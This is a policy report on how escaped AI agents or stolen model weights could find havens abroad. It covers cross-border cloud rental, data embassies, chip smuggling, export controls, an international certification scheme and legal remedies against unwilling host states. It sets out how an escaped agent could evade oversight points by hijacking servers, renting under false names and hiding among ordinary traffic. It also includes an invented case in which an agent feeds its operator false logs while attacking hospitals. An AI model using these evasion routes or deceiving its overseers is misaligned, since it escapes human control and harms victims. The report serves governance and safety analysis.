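A customer in one country can rent a machine in a second country from a company based in a third. The customer's government can arrest them, the company's government can order the company to end the service, and the government where the machine is located can seize the machine. If the customer is an escaped agent, it has no home country, so only the other two governments could act.

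Ordinary companies already take advantage of this separation. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. This was legal because the restrictions on the parent companies did not cover their subsidiaries. Spyware vendors did something similar earlier. When Israel's export controls kept the Israeli firm QuaDream out of the European market, it reached customers there through a subsidiary abroad.

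American developers may also soon keep more of their weights overseas. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia for the most advanced AI. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that spies or insiders could steal weights from such sites, and that local law may let the host government demand data or changes to operations. Data centres are also hard to hide or defend. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East.

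Brookings raises questions for later research and does not yet estimate how likely any of this is. These sites would probably be a poor hiding place for an escaped agent, because American companies and officials will watch them closely. The greater danger is that weights will leak from them and be run elsewhere.

### Data embassies

A data embassy is a site where a country keeps servers on another country's territory under its own law. Estonia stores backup copies of government records at one in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement that bars Luxembourg's officials from entering without Estonia's consent.

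Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025, would extend the idea to commercial computing. In one version, a company could host foreign customers' data in Saudi Arabia under the law of an approved foreign state, and Saudi authorities would help enforce that state's court orders.

A server in a data embassy would fall under a foreign state's law, much as a ship falls under the law of its flag state. If the foreign state enforced that law, a stray AI system would be no safer there than in the state's own territory. But if the foreign state did nothing and the host had promised to stay out, neither would switch the machine off. Nobody has reported a stolen model or stray agent in a data embassy, and governments that negotiate these agreements could prevent the problem by reserving the host's right to enter in an emergency.

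### Smuggled chips

Thieves with their own chips would not need a cloud company. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but many get there anyway. By December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s in about eight months. At around $30,000 a chip, that would be more than 5,000 chips, enough to run several hundred copies of the trillion-parameter model.

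The total is probably far larger. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, enough power to run about 1.2 million H200s in servers. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, and part of their evidence is private. Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so the difference suggests that many servers arrive through other countries.

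Some of these servers are ordinary ones that anyone may sell to China. But those arriving from Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server costs. That is also close to a year's rent for eight H200s, so a group planning to run a stolen model for more than a year might prefer to buy.

Smuggled chips are useful mainly to a state or a well-funded gang. An agent acting alone could order a server online, but a person would have to unpack it and plug it in.

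### Which checks are law

Most of the rules in force control who may buy or rent American chips. The proposals that would do more to expose a stolen or escaped system have not become law.

| Check | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US export licences for advanced chips going to China and, since November, five more countries | Law |
| US licences for chips in data centres that do large amounts of work for Chinese companies | Law since 19 November |
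| Checks on remote users by Chinese buyers of certain American chips | Licence condition since January |
| US identity checks on foreign cloud customers generally | Proposed; President Trump revoked a 2023 order |
| US export control on model weights | Repealed in November, never enforced |
| Location checks on exported chips | Bill before Congress |
| Meters inside chips that count computation | Research |

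US policy on chip exports has gone back and forth. In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China and began to judge each case separately (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The Federal Register text requires the buyer to screen remote users. In May BIS reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply a Chinese-owned company even if it is outside China (*Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026).

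The November rule covers renting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips. A data centre could run more than 90 copies of the trillion-parameter model for Chinese companies without reaching it.

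The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or further licence rules. These measures would pressure governments much as a financial blacklist does.

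Companies quickly went further than the rule required. Nvidia had already told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that after the rule came out, chip sellers told smaller AI cloud companies they would supply nothing if any capacity went to Chinese firms. Banks behaved similarly under FATF's grey list. Cloud companies evidently take threats to their chip supply seriously.

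But these measures target Chinese companies. The November rule would not cover a thief using a shell company in Cyprus or an agent with no nationality. It also repealed the export category for model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025. Stealing weights is still a crime, but that category would also have made it an export offence to send certain weights abroad.

Identity checks on all cloud customers would be more relevant. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies verify who their customers are, keep records of the computing they use, and cut off those who break the rules. It also mentions disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. To bill customers, cloud companies already collect much of the information they would need. An executive order of October 2023 aimed to make American providers identify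 their foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Even a mandatory scheme could miss a single copy. Some proposals would alert the authorities only when a customer's computing use passed a threshold, and Ansari notes that customers can divide their work among providers or countries. Heim and colleagues warned that AI work could move to places with weaker oversight unless many governments took part. Their proposal also focused mainly on frontier developers, who are much easier to spot than someone renting eight chips.

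Congress is considering location checks for chips in the Chip Security Act, which it may add to the annual defence bill. One way to check a chip's location is to have it answer signals from a trusted computer. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The American chip industry's trade association has called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

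The bill would not necessarily require such signals. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections instead. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the chips first. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. A location check would help against smuggling but would not show what a chip was running, so an H200 in a licensed Frankfurt data centre would pass even if it were running a stolen model.

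Meters inside the chips would reveal more about how people use them. Ansari found no working prototype and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the new chips would then take another four years to become common.

### The dispute over lenient AI rules

Some writers want countries to compete for AI companies by offering lighter rules. Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI—Or a Roadblock?* recommends "flags of convenience" for AI and names Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador as promising ones. It argues that governments serve people better when those people can go elsewhere, and that licensing protects established companies from competitors. It warns that the US-registered share of world merchant shipping capacity fell from 50 percent in the 1950s to 0.57 percent.

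A licensing system designed with the help of the largest companies could well keep smaller ones out, and a company that moves to Singapore for better service harms nobody. But most of the advantages the article lists are low taxes and quick registration, which have little to do with AI safety. Estonia is in the EU, so the AI Act applies there. Singapore, the article's top choice, has strong courts that could order a cloud company to shut down a stray system. It is also one of five countries where the United States now requires chip licences because of the risk of smuggling.

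Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that politicians and companies exaggerate the cost of regulation in order to block it. The paper mainly disputes the claim that a country must drop safety rules to win an AI race, which Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". The claim assumes that a lead gained by deregulating would last, that rules slow companies down considerably, and that the faster country would end up safer. Abiri rejects all three. The measured gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months, and investment tends to flow towards regulated markets.

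Companies that threaten to leave a jurisdiction over its rules have usually stayed so far. OpenAI's chief executive warned in 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but the company stayed. Most foreign banks also stayed when they faced a similar choice under FATCA.

Abiri's argument also has weaknesses. Much of the research it cites on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to software. And if AI abilities spread within months, lax rules will do less to secure a lead, but strict rules in one country will also do less to contain those abilities.

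For escaped systems, the dispute matters mostly because it could affect whether data centres must record who rents their chips. A country could tax AI companies lightly and leave their products unregulated while still requiring those records. Dropping that requirement to attract business would make the country much more useful to thieves.

### Whether open-weight models make havens irrelevant

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download the models and run them on their own machines. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A sceptic could reasonably argue that nobody needs a haven for stolen weights when nearly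 equivalent ones are free and legal almost everywhere.

The progress of free models is a strong objection to worrying about stolen copies of older ones. A thief who took a year to set up a secret data centre might find that a free model had overtaken the stolen one. People can also get a model without safeguards by means other than theft. Gomes cites research in which ten training examples, costing less than 20 cents, were enough to undo a model's safety training.

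Stolen weights would still give thieves a few months' lead over open ones. That matters in hacking, where an attacker with a better model can find flaws before defenders have fixed them. Thieves might also take a model that its developer had withheld from the public, which could put them further ahead than the gap between public models suggests.

Stolen weights would be outside the developer's control. Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to collect nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, which could be used to train a rival model. A developer can close such accounts, and OpenAI suspended users connected to Alibaba over similar suspicions. But a developer could not cut off someone who had a copy of the weights, and that person could keep training the model without paying to build it from scratch.

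Open-weight models make escape easier for agents that nobody directs. An agent built on one would not have to steal anything, and it could run from the start on hardware its developer does not control. To meet the definition of full escape, it would only need to keep itself running. Laws against possessing stolen weights would not apply to its host, so a government would need another legal ground for shutting it down, such as the harm it was doing. The spread of open-weight models makes havens less important for hiding weights, but an agent that defrauds people abroad still benefits from a host country that leaves it alone.

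## A proposal to certify countries for AI oversight

A country that left an uncontrolled AI system running on its territory would currently face no set penalty. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes to change this by making trade depend on how well each country oversees AI. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would audit governments and certify those that met a shared minimum standard. Certified countries would refuse AI products from uncertified countries and could also refuse to sell them chips.

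The plan covers only civilian AI, not systems that a state builds for purposes such as defence or intelligence. It would therefore not cover a stolen model that a government used for spying.

### What a country would have to do

The IAIO would certify states, not companies. Each country's regulator would inspect the companies there, and international auditors would check whether the country had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. Trager and colleagues chose this arrangement partly to protect trade secrets, since foreign auditors would not need to inspect the leading AI companies.

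The proposal outlines one possible set of standards, with three kinds of licence. Developers would need a licence for each model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations. Companies that train large models would also need a company licence, which would depend on their security and past compliance. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third kind. Their operators would have to account for every chip they bought, protect models from theft, turn away unlicensed AI companies, and report customers who trained frontier models or used them for high-risk purposes.

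The data-centre licence would help most against an escaped system, because it would require somebody to know what large customers were doing. But a threshold of 1,000 chips is much too high to catch a single copy. At eight H200s a copy, a data centre could run 125 copies of the trillion-parameter model without a licence. The threshold is only an example, and governments could lower it, but they would then have many more small operators to inspect.

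A country that could not afford its own regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, although its government would still have to punish offenders. This is one of the proposal's more useful parts for dealing with escaped systems, since states that lack the means to act are among those more likely to host them.

### Why enforcement would be a condition

Under the import rule, a certified country would admit an AI product only if every country in the product's supply chain was certified. Under the export rule, a certified country would not send chips or other AI inputs to uncertified countries.

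Trade penalties often fail because each country would rather let others bear the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues suggest making both bans a condition of certification. A country that kept trading with an uncertified one would risk losing its own certificate, and with it access to all the other certified markets. Enforcement would continue by default, and states that wanted to relax it would face the collective-action problem of organising a change to the rules. FATCA similarly made participating banks withhold tax from some payments to banks that stayed out.

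The stronger version would be harder to launch, because the founding members would have to commit to penalties in advance. It could also unravel if a major market left and others followed. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could start it and let the trade rules draw in the rest. That makes the choice of founders critical. A group without the United States, for example, would have little control over the supply of advanced chips.

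Trager and colleagues also cite research finding that most international treaties had not achieved their aims, but that treaties with trade or financial penalties did better. The finding about penalties is encouraging but not conclusive, since governments may accept such penalties mainly on matters where they already agree.

The bans would also have to survive a challenge under international trade law. The main agreements on goods and services allow restrictions that are necessary to protect life or health, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily or serve as a "disguised restriction on international trade". A separate exception covers essential security interests. A panel at the World Trade Organization would probably weigh four things:

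- how important the public interest is
- how much the ban contributes to protecting it
- how severely the ban restricts trade
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available

Trager and colleagues expect the bans to pass if they are effective at reducing the risks. That condition is hard to meet because a ban that customs officers could not apply would reduce very little risk. As companies use AI to make a wider range of ordinary goods, the import rule would also come closer to a general embargo, which would be harder to defend as the least restrictive option.

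### Aviation audits

The proposal draws on shipping and FATF's lists, but its closest model is civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, audits how well governments oversee their airlines, airports and air traffic control.

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* explains the method. In the audits of 2022 to 2024, auditors worked from a list of 790 questions about a country's laws, staff, inspections and enforcement. They marked each one satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable, and calculated a score:

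score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

By the end of 2024 ICAO had audited 187 countries, and the average score was 68.67 percent, or about 540 satisfactory answers if all 790 questions applied to a country. The six countries it had not audited include Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen. An AI auditor would probably have the same trouble reaching the countries with the weakest governments.

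Countries do much better on passing laws than on acting when something is wrong.

| Part of oversight | World | Europe and North Atlantic | West and Central Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aviation law | 78.3% | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| Continuing surveillance | 63.1% | 76.8% | 48.5% |
| Resolving safety problems | 57.1% | 70.5% | 35.7% |

West and Central Africa scores almost as well as Europe on legislation but only about half as well on resolving problems. An IAIO that looked mainly at statutes would miss this difference. Resolving problems is what matters for an escaped AI system, because a law against stray systems is no use unless someone goes to the data centre to enforce it.

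The audits seem to help somewhat. ICAO compared successive audits of the same countries over ten years and found that scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.3. Fatal accidents have declined since the programme began in 1999, but ICAO also credits better technology and other safety measures.

Audits are also slow. ICAO audited Nigeria in August and September 2023 and gave it a score of 70.12 percent. According to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), the team checking its corrections on site started work in April 2026, more than two and a half years later.

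### The American downgrade of Mexico

ICAO cannot ground an airline. Much of the pressure on countries to meet its standards comes from national regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which began its own assessments of foreign governments in 1992. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessments (IASA) Program*, the FAA judges whether a country can meet ICAO standards, not whether an individual airline can.

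A country that passes is in Category 1 and one that fails is in Category 2. According to FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer American scrutiny, but may not add any. Airlines not already flying there may not start. The one exception is for new services that use aircraft and crew hired from an airline in good standing. This does little harm because a competent regulator still supervises those flights.

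On 25 May 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2, which meant that American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own flight codes (*Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment*, 2021). The head of Mexico's air transport chamber said the downgrade cost the country's airlines more than $1 billion, according to Skift (2023). Argus Media calculated that Mexican airlines' share of the market between the two countries fell from 32 percent to about 27 percent. Shepardson reported for Reuters that Mexico overhauled its civil aviation law. Mexico also accepted American technical help, and it regained Category 1 in September 2023, after 28 months.

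The downgrade put pressure on the Mexican government by hurting airlines that the FAA had not accused of anything, much as a FATF listing hurts honest traders. It also let American airlines take business from Mexican ones. A critic quoted by Courthouse News argued that the technical grounds masked economic motives. The FAA's help to Mexico is evidence against that claim, but any country that judges its competitors will face the same suspicion. An AI certificate would raise even more suspicion, because the countries best able to write the standards are also home to the largest AI companies.

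### What could serve as a port for AI

Inspectors can check aircraft when they land and ships when they dock, but an AI model can serve people in a country without running there. Governments would have to choose another point at which to check it, and there are five main candidates.

| Possible port | Who controls it | What inspectors could check | How an escaped agent could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
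| Chip purchase | Chipmakers, dealers, customs | The buyer, the destination, the chip's identity number | Rent or hijack chips that somebody else bought |
| Cloud rental | Cloud companies, data-centre operators | The customer, the amount of computing, the machine itself | Hijack a machine, or have a person set up private hardware |
| Payment | Banks, payment companies, crypto exchanges | Who is paying whom | Use stolen computing, or pay in cryptocurrency without an exchange |
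| Network connection | Internet carriers and exchanges | Addresses and volume of traffic, but rarely encrypted contents | Hide among ordinary traffic; it cannot do without a connection |
| Sale to customers | Online platforms, shops, customs | The seller, and whether its country has a certificate | Steal instead of selling, or sell through a front company |

The network connection is the only point of inspection an agent cannot avoid if it is to affect the outside world, but it is also where inspectors can see the least. A carrier can tell that a data centre is busy, but an escaped agent's encrypted traffic may look like any other customer's.

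Cloud rental is the closest equivalent to a port. The operator deals with the customer every month, while a chip dealer may see the buyer only once. The operator can also inspect the machine as well as the customer's paperwork. An agent that rented servers under a false name would have to get past the operator's identity checks. If the agent had hijacked a server instead, the operator might find it only by monitoring what the machine was doing.

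Checks on chip sales could still help inspectors decide which buildings to visit. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a register that gives each AI chip a unique number. The chips that run a model could then be identified much as ships are by their IMO numbers, although the model's weights have no such identifier. The register would be most useful for finding large private clusters that are never rented out, and least useful where smugglers had already removed chips from the official supply.

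The import rule depends on sales to customers, which are probably the worst point of control for escaped or uncontrolled AI systems. The rule would work against a company that sold a chatbot from a lenient country, but not against an agent that lived by fraud, because the agent would never submit a product for import.

### AI hidden inside ordinary goods

The import rule would be hard to apply even to honest trade. A customs officer can test a toy for lead, but cannot inspect a car part to find out which AI model helped design it or where that model ran.

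Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export controls to need further development. They point to forestry, where certifiers follow timber through every company that handles it, and to techniques for marking digital files so that buyers can trace their origin. Both could work among companies that want to keep a certificate, but thieves would want to remove the marks and lie about the origin.

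One version of the import rule also has a gap, because it requires only that the AI behind a product was trained in a certified country. A model trained in California and then stolen would meet that requirement. The broader version, which covers the whole supply chain, would exclude the thieves' products if they ran the model in an uncertified country, but someone would still have to prove where it had run.

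### Whether the leading states would accept an audit

The United States and China might see an international auditor as a spy. To address this, Trager and colleagues mainly propose that each country inspect its own companies. If auditors needed sensitive information, they could copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which lets only a few staff bound by nondisclosure agreements see national intelligence. A state could also recommend a safety standard without revealing the technical reasons for it, though others might then be slower to adopt it. Reserving board seats for the most advanced countries might make joining more attractive.

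A powerful state can accept this kind of scrutiny, as the United States has in aviation. ICAO has audited the FAA and found no significant safety concerns, according to The Air Current.

But the great powers all want aircraft to stay in the air, and Trager and colleagues concede that those powers share fewer interests on AI. The United States has already stayed out of the Common Reporting Standard, and it has little reason to fear losing access to AI chips, since many of the most advanced ones are American designs.

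### A system that sells nothing

An escaped agent has no export business to lose, so the threat of closed markets would not deter it. Trager and colleagues do not discuss this case directly, but their penalties fall on the host country, which trades and wants chips. The effect of the penalties would then depend on how much the host cares about losing access to markets and chips.

A government that profits from lax oversight would weigh its income from hosting against what it would lose without certification, and might well comply. An indifferent government would have its first reason to pay attention. A government that lacks the means to oversee AI would need help more than threats. Aviation offers a good precedent. After ICAO found serious problems in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials. Certification would probably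 have the least effect on a strong state that wanted an uncontrolled model for itself, especially if that state had helped found the scheme.

Certifying a country would also do little to show whether a particular system was running there. Germany and the Netherlands would presumably pass any reasonable audit, yet bulletproof hosts used data centres in both for years. Certification could make a government more likely to respond to a warning, but somebody would still have to find the system and report it.

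### Later designs

More recent proposals rely less on trade and more on the chips themselves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments halt dangerous training runs. It combines a global chip register and identity checks on buyers with export controls, production limits and restrictions built into the hardware. One hardware restriction, offline licensing, would make a chip stop working unless its owner kept obtaining new licences. Others would cap the number of operations a chip could perform or limit how many chips could work together.

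Offline licensing could be valuable against thieves with smuggled chips, because the chips would eventually stop working even if nobody knew where they were. It would not stop a stolen model from running on properly licensed chips in a rented server. The wider plan also targets training, and its thresholds reflect this. A typical proposed limit for a cluster, according to Al Ramiah and colleagues, is 10²⁰ operations per second. That is roughly 100,000 H200s, far more than thieves would need to run a stolen model. Al Ramiah and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready to use.

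The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, instead recommends a system centred on the United Nations. Its *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues that technology controls have made cooperation harder and failed to stop AI from spreading. This is not a neutral view, since China is the main target of American chip controls, but it shows how difficult it might be to get China to join a scheme that penalises countries by restricting chip exports.

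The World Internet Conference's next study, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), comes closer to an audit. It assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30 percent of the countries had reasonably stable arrangements for recognising one another's certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders. Only seven had such arrangements for sharing warnings across borders and holding joint exercises, and six had them for reporting incidents.

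These results come from documents alone, without site visits like ICAO's, and the aviation scores suggest that countries look better in their own documents than they do in practice. The sample also leaves out Russia and small registry states such as Panama, Liberia and Comoros. The study carries no penalties and includes a warning not to treat it as a ranking. Its only suggestion on hardware is that countries explore attestation, in which a chip supplies cryptographic evidence about the system it is part of or the software it is running.

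### What governments have done

No government is known to have adopted the certification plan. Trager and colleagues hoped that a global summit would start the process and that states would agree on the organisation's structure within six months. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration but did not create a certifying body.

Governments have set up other institutions since. In July 2026 a UN scientific panel published its first findings on AI, and the UN held a global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. The same month, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose aims include safe and fair AI development. The World Internet Conference's account mentions no power for the new organization to audit its members or restrict their trade.

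Of the rules in force, the American chip rules of November 2026 are the most similar to the export half of the plan. They put pressure on countries through which chips might reach China, but a country cannot earn an exemption by showing that it would find and shut down an uncontrolled AI system.

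## Stopping a system hosted in a country that will not act

A country that did not care about losing a certificate could leave an escaped agent running. Other governments would then have to change that country's mind, act on its territory without permission, or put up with the damage. Even a government with the machines on its own soil might struggle to stop an agent in time.

### Six steps on home soil

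Colgan and colleagues, in their October 2026 report from Brown University, list the possible responses in order of escalation, ending with cutting the electricity, which is the most costly and least precise. In their invented example, a mid-sized American firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and takes payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm sees nothing wrong because the agent gives it false logs.

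The last column of the table extends their ladder to a machine in another country, which their report does not cover.

| Step | Who acts | Why it can fail in the United States | If the machine is abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough | Investigators can demand fewer records |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud company | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about | A foreign cloud company may ignore the request |
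| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control | The same problem |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time | Usually only a local court can force the operator to act |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, data-centre operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable | A government can compel only the carriers within its reach |
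| 6. Cut the grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent reaches compute abroad | Only the host government can order it |

In the invented case, the developer's licence controls what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no way to switch off the adapted agent. If the firm and the data centre do not act voluntarily, the government's most realistic option is to go to court. A judge could order the operator to shut the machines down, but the agent might copy itself to another site while the case was still being argued. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that US electricity law has no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because its computers are harming people elsewhere.

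Officials might also disagree about whether the situation was serious enough to justify acting. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. A capable system could exploit this uncertainty by deceiving the people who would order the shutdown.

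The Brown report deals with moderately dangerous systems on machines that people can identify. In an emergency that threatened the whole country, officials might cut the power before resolving the legal questions, but they could not do that in another country.

### What a host country owes others

Suppose the agent copies itself to servers that a shell company has rented abroad and keeps attacking hospitals in the country it left. That country's government asks the host government to shut the servers down, which delays for weeks and then refuses.

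The host country's main legal duty is not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The International Court of Justice stated this duty in 1949 in the Corfu Channel case, which arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946 and dozens of sailors died. The court ruled that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. But it also ruled that Britain violated Albanian sovereignty by later sweeping the channel for mines without permission, partly to collect evidence. The case therefore supports both the victim's complaint against the host and the host's objection to foreign states dealing with the problem themselves.

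Lawyers call the host country's duty "due diligence", and governments disagree about whether it binds them in cyberspace. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a legal reference page from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, lists Australia, France, Germany, Japan and eight other countries among those that consider it binding. The African Union and Ireland also consider it binding. Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand have described it as a voluntary norm. UNIDIR's *Due Diligence in Cyberspace* (2023) describes the version that UN experts put forward in the same way. One sceptical government that CCDCOE quotes argues that states would not call the norm non-binding if their practice had already made it law.

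Even if the duty is binding, the host state breaches it only if that state knows, or should know, about the agent. Austria and the African Union say that controlling a territory does not prove knowledge of everything that happens there, and Austria adds that a state need not monitor its networks at all times. The victim's first step should therefore be to tell the host which servers are involved.

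The victim does not have to know who is behind the attack. In Austria's example, a state traces a ransomware attack to another country but cannot clearly attribute it. The second country breaches its duty if it rejects the allegation and refuses to investigate. This helps with an agent that nobody directs, because the victim may never find a person to blame.

The period of delay is harder to judge because the duty requires a reasonable effort, not success, and what is reasonable depends partly on the country's means. A host country with few investigators might need weeks. Canada would still expect a country with limited technical ability to respond once it knew about the activity, and Austria considers informing the victim the bare minimum, but neither sets a deadline. The later refusal would be a clear breach, at least for governments that accept the duty.

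The harm must also be serious enough for the duty to apply. Denmark excludes mere inconvenience and minor disruption, and the Czech Republic requires serious adverse consequences, which can include harm to hospitals. The harm from an agent that took small sums from many private customers might fall below that threshold. Most governments also describe the duty in terms of computer misuse by states, criminals or other people. Costa Rica's version fits an escaped agent better, because it applies to some harms regardless of who or what causes them. No government is known to have applied the duty to software acting on its own.

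### Countermeasures and remote shutdown

The victim state can always respond in unfriendly but lawful ways, such as imposing sanctions or expelling diplomats. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes these measures as often inadequate. If the host state has broken international law, the victim can also take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, intended to make the host comply.

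A victim state cannot lawfully take countermeasures against a host state that could not have known about the agent. A national position on UNIDIR's Cyber Policy Portal warns that such a host could take countermeasures in response. Countermeasures are also legally risky while the host is delaying, because the delay may not yet be a breach. The victim has a much stronger case once the host has refused to act. Denmark explicitly accepts that a failure of due diligence can justify countermeasures.

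According to another position on the Cyber Policy Portal, the victim must generally demand that the host stop the wrongdoing, and must also notify the host of its countermeasures. In an urgent case, the victim can skip the notice but must still make the demand. This exception could be important because a public announcement might also alert the agent.

Countermeasures must be proportionate and must not involve force. They need not involve computers, so the victim could instead suspend its obligations under a trade agreement with the host. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 06*, a country repeatedly fails to help stop attacks from its territory, including one that causes many casualties abroad, and somebody then floods the country's own networks with traffic. Such a flood might pressure the government, but it might not reach the machine running the agent.

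The more direct option is to break into the server and switch the agent off. Governments disagree about whether this is unlawful to begin with. Kurosaki describes three main positions:

- France and the African Union consider any unauthorised access by a state to computers in another country a violation of sovereignty.
- Most Western governments require physical damage, a loss of function or interference with government functions. Disabling a server would probably count as a loss of function.
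- Britain does not accept that a separate rule on sovereignty yet exists in international law, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position.

A British government might therefore consider a remote shutdown lawful without calling it a countermeasure. For most other governments, the host's refusal to act would be an important part of the justification. Even then, "countermeasure" is an awkward term for a remote shutdown, because a countermeasure is supposed to get the host to meet its obligation, and here the other state carries out that obligation itself.

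Kurosaki thinks the law is moving towards the French and African position, partly because governments want protection for their own AI systems. Copying a model's weights leaves the original working normally, so under the second position the theft may not violate sovereignty. A stricter rule would give governments a better legal case against foreign spies who steal weights. It would also protect the servers of a country that shelters a stolen model.

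A host that cannot act may have done nothing wrong. The victim could still plead necessity, which does not depend on wrongdoing by the host. Necessity excuses an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The Government of Japan accepts that states may invoke necessity in response to cyber operations, but Kurosaki calls the plea narrow and contested. It would be hard to use against an agent that was quietly preparing to cause harm later.

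### Force against an "unwilling or unable" host

The UN Charter generally forbids a state from using force in another state's territory without that state's consent or the Security Council's authorisation, except in self-defence against an armed attack. Some governments claim that self-defence also covers attacks by armed groups based in a country that is unwilling or unable to stop them.

Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* traces this claim through South African action in Zambia in 1980, Israeli attacks in Lebanon in 1981 and Turkish operations in Iraq in the 1990s. The United States relied on the claim when it killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011. It remains controversial because it lets the attacked state decide whether another government has done enough.

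The agent's thefts would almost certainly not amount to an armed attack. Attacks on hospitals might, if patients died. Terranova lists cyber operations that kill or seriously injure people among the attacks that most states agree would justify force. The victim state could then cite the host's refusal as proof that the host was unwilling to act. It would still need to argue that software with no human in charge can commit an armed attack, which is a new question.

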